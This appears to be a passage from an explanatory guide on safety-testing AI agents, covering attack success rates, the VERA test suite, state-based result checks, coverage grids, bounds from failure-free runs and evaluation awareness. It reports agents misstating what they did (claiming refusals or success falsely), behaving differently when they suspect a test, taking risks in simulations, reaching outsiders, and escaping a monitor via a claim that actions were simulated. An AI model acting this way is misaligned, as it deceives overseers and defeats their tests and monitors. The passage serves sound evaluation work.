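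These percentages measure how often a determined search finds a failure. If an agent had a 12% chance of causing harm on each attempt, ten independent attempts would produce at least one harm 72% of the time, even if the wording never improved. Everyday users don't keep revising their requests until the agent fails, but millions of people phrase their requests in different ways, and some will happen to use the wordings that such a search finds.

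One user wanted a server account with limited access, and the agent turned on password logins for the whole server, which made it easier to break into. Vague requests to clean up led agents to delete too much. Jones and colleagues counted cases where the agent misread what the user wanted and excluded slips such as clicking the wrong button. The misreadings carried over to other models. When seven other agents tried 117 of the confirmed instructions three times each, between 35% and 54% of the instructions caused harm at least once, depending on the agent. Testers can compare the original and reworded instructions to find out which phrase changed the agent's behaviour.

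### Automated testing at scale

Writing hundreds of realistic tests by hand is slow. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes VERA, a system that automates most of the work. VERA sorted material from about 800 research papers into 124 risks, 77 attack methods and 30 types of environment. It combined these into 39,078 possible tests and turned 1,600 of them into working cases. Each case has a starting state, a harm to look for and a program that checks whether the harm occurred.

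Every test runs in an isolated environment with working email, code hosting, payments, messaging and web search. A second agent plays the user for up to ten turns, adapting its messages to the tested agent's replies. Feng and colleagues tested four agents, using models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and GLM-5.2.

| Setting and what it measures | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw | Hermes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
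| Attack through user messages: harm occurred | 95.2% | 91.1% | 82.8% | 93.4% | 90.6% |
| Attack through messages and tool results: harm occurred | 93.1% | 95.8% | 89.1% | 97.8% | 93.9% |
| No attack: agent completed the task | 80.1% | 69.1% | 58.0% | 74.8% | 70.5% |

The checks in the last row's setting establish only whether the agent finished the job, so the 29.5% figure does not mean that agents caused harm in that share of ordinary tasks. VERA therefore measures how well agents resist a persistent attacker, and its figures provide little evidence about harm from honest misunderstandings. Its method of checking results is useful for studying both kinds of risk.

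### Checking what actually changed

VERA's programs check the state of the environment first. If that is inconclusive, they check the log of tool calls. They rely on the agent's reply only when the reply itself is the harm, such as when it discloses a password. An agent may say it refused a harmful command it had already run, or report success when the command had no effect. The log can also be misleading, because it records attempts, which may have failed.

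In the database job, suppose the agent reports that it has deleted 40 test records. A test that checks only whether those records are gone will pass the agent. Comparing the whole database before and after might reveal that 12 real orders were deleted too, because they were linked to the test records. Testers should therefore specify what must stay the same as well as what should change. VERA can miss unintended damage because, if the agent playing the attacker reports that it failed, the system records that no harm occurred, without running the check.

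The final state also doesn't show some harms. If the agent emailed the customer list to a stranger, the database would look untouched, and if it opened a network route and then closed it, the final state might show no trace. The log can reveal both actions. It can also show that an agent got lucky, such as when it deleted from the right database without checking which one it was.

The agent's own account can still help show whether it recognized a danger. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark of risky add-ons for agents, distinguishes an agent that runs something dangerous unawares from one that reports the danger and runs it anyway. Both cause the same damage, but better information might help only the unaware agent. The benchmark also has a category for agents that avoid the danger and finish the task without telling the user, who may then run the same add-on elsewhere.

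### Choosing combinations of conditions

Robotics researchers use a *situation-coverage grid* to find situations that nobody has tested, where even good checks are of little use. Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, built one for a vehicle that patrols a warehouse. The grid's four yes-or-no conditions are whether the vehicle is passing through a door, and whether an obstacle, a person or another vehicle is nearby. These make $2^4 = 16$ situations, and testers can mark which ones they have tried.

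In this preliminary example, Proma and colleagues assume that the four situations with both a door and an obstacle never came up in testing. They leave these out of their safety calculation, although a box in a doorway is an obvious hazard. The grid at least shows this omission, which a total of several thousand completed test runs would not.

They also estimate how one situation turns into another. With nothing nearby, the vehicle has a 1% chance of failure at the next step, but about a 20% chance within the next nine steps, because a person or another vehicle may appear. Testing each situation separately would miss the risk from these changes. A software agent faces the same problem when someone changes a server's settings halfway through a job.

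For the database agent, the conditions might be whether the server holds production data, whether its label is wrong, whether the latest backup is missing and whether a colleague is making changes. Testers can easily run all 16 combinations of these. Ten conditions would make 1,024 combinations, and each needs several runs because agents do not behave the same way every time. Six well-chosen combinations are enough to test every pair of conditions in all four arrangements of true and false. But three conditions have eight such arrangements, so six combinations must miss some, perhaps including a production server that is labeled as staging and whose latest backup is missing. Testers should add the combinations they have most reason to fear.

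Covering more situations does not always make a test better. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) compared simulated pedestrians that moved at random with ones that chose when to step into the road. In small groups, the pedestrians with more ability to make decisions produced more useful near-collisions but covered fewer situations, because each test ended as soon as it became useful.

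### What 300 runs without a failure establish

A grid helps testers find dangerous conditions, but it does not tell them how often an agent will fail at work. For that, they need runs on randomly drawn tasks, and the earlier figure of about 300 clean runs for 99% reliability comes from a short calculation. If an agent's true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is $(1-p)^{300}$. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance would be

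$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

A rate above 1% would therefore produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance to exactly 5% gives the upper bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 1%. When no run fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

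The bound applies only to the conditions the testers sampled. If they left out situations that make up 2% of the agent's real work, the agent could fail every time in those, and its overall failure rate could be nearly 3%. The bound is also weaker for any one situation. If testers divide 300 runs equally among 12 situations, each gets 25, and 25 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 11% in that situation.

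The runs may also not be independent. Running one scenario 300 times measures how the agent handles that scenario, but counts as only one example of the agent's work. Runs can influence each other, as they did in the UK hacking tests. If testers fix the agent after a failure, they need 300 new runs, since the old ones tested a different system.

### When an agent suspects a test

All of this assumes that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in real use, which evaluation awareness makes doubtful. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises measurements from 2025. In one benchmark of 1,000 records, models separated tests from real use with scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about being in a test in up to a third of runs that looked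 for scheming. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training.

For their own benchmark, Li and colleagues collected 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did better than its predecessors. All the models rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use, which makes the comparison less precise than it looks. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in the answers.

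These scores measure what a model can do when asked. While working, a model may never consider whether it is being tested, or it may recognise a test and behave as usual. Some evidence suggests, however, that recognition affects behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals associated with recognising a test.

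An agent that is more careful when it suspects a test can pass every test run and still fail more often in real tasks than the results indicate. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 90% of test runs and never fails in those runs, but fails 5% of the time when it suspects nothing. It would have about a one in five chance of completing 300 test runs without a failure. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its real tasks, it will fail in 4.5% of them, more than four times the bound that the testers calculated. The calculation would be correct, but the bound would apply only if the agent suspected a test as often in real tasks as it did in the test runs.

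Suspicion can also make behaviour worse, because an agent that thinks nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid, as Anthropic's models did on the internet. Paired tests offer some protection, because a general increase in caution affects both versions and leaves a smaller difference between them. They help less if the planted danger itself reveals the test.

### Realistic tests and limited deployment

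Testers can make tests harder to recognise by using tasks from real work and copies of real systems, with their clutter and inconsistent names. OpenAI researchers have proposed taking real conversations and having the model under test rewrite the last reply. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from models in the same family as the one under test, and suggest that testers publish how recognisable a test is alongside its results.

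Making a test realistic also creates risks. Copies of real systems may contain customers' personal data, so testers have to replace it without making the copy look artificial. Working internet access makes a test more realistic, but it also allowed agents in the UK tests to reach people outside the tests. It is safer to simulate the outside services and accept that some agents will notice the simulation.

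The remaining uncertainty is a reason to begin with a small, monitored deployment. The accounts office could first have the expenses agent propose changes while a clerk does the work, then compare the two. This puts nobody's claim at risk, but the agent never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. Next, the agent could file 20 real claims a day, with every change reversible and a program comparing the folder with what should have changed. Reaching 300 claims would take 15 working days. If the agent's failure rate were 1%, about three of them would go wrong, and the staff who submitted them might have to wait for their money.

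A limited trial is tolerable for expenses but not for a hospital's drug orders, where it can do serious harm before anyone learns from it. It also misses failures that depend on scale, such as the queue of requests that stopped Waymo's taxis, and rare conditions that do not arise during the trial. Monitoring can fail too. Anthropic's monitor flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claim that everything was simulated, so the office should judge the agent mainly by changes in the folder. Staff will report a missing payment sooner than a bank detail sent to the wrong person, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.
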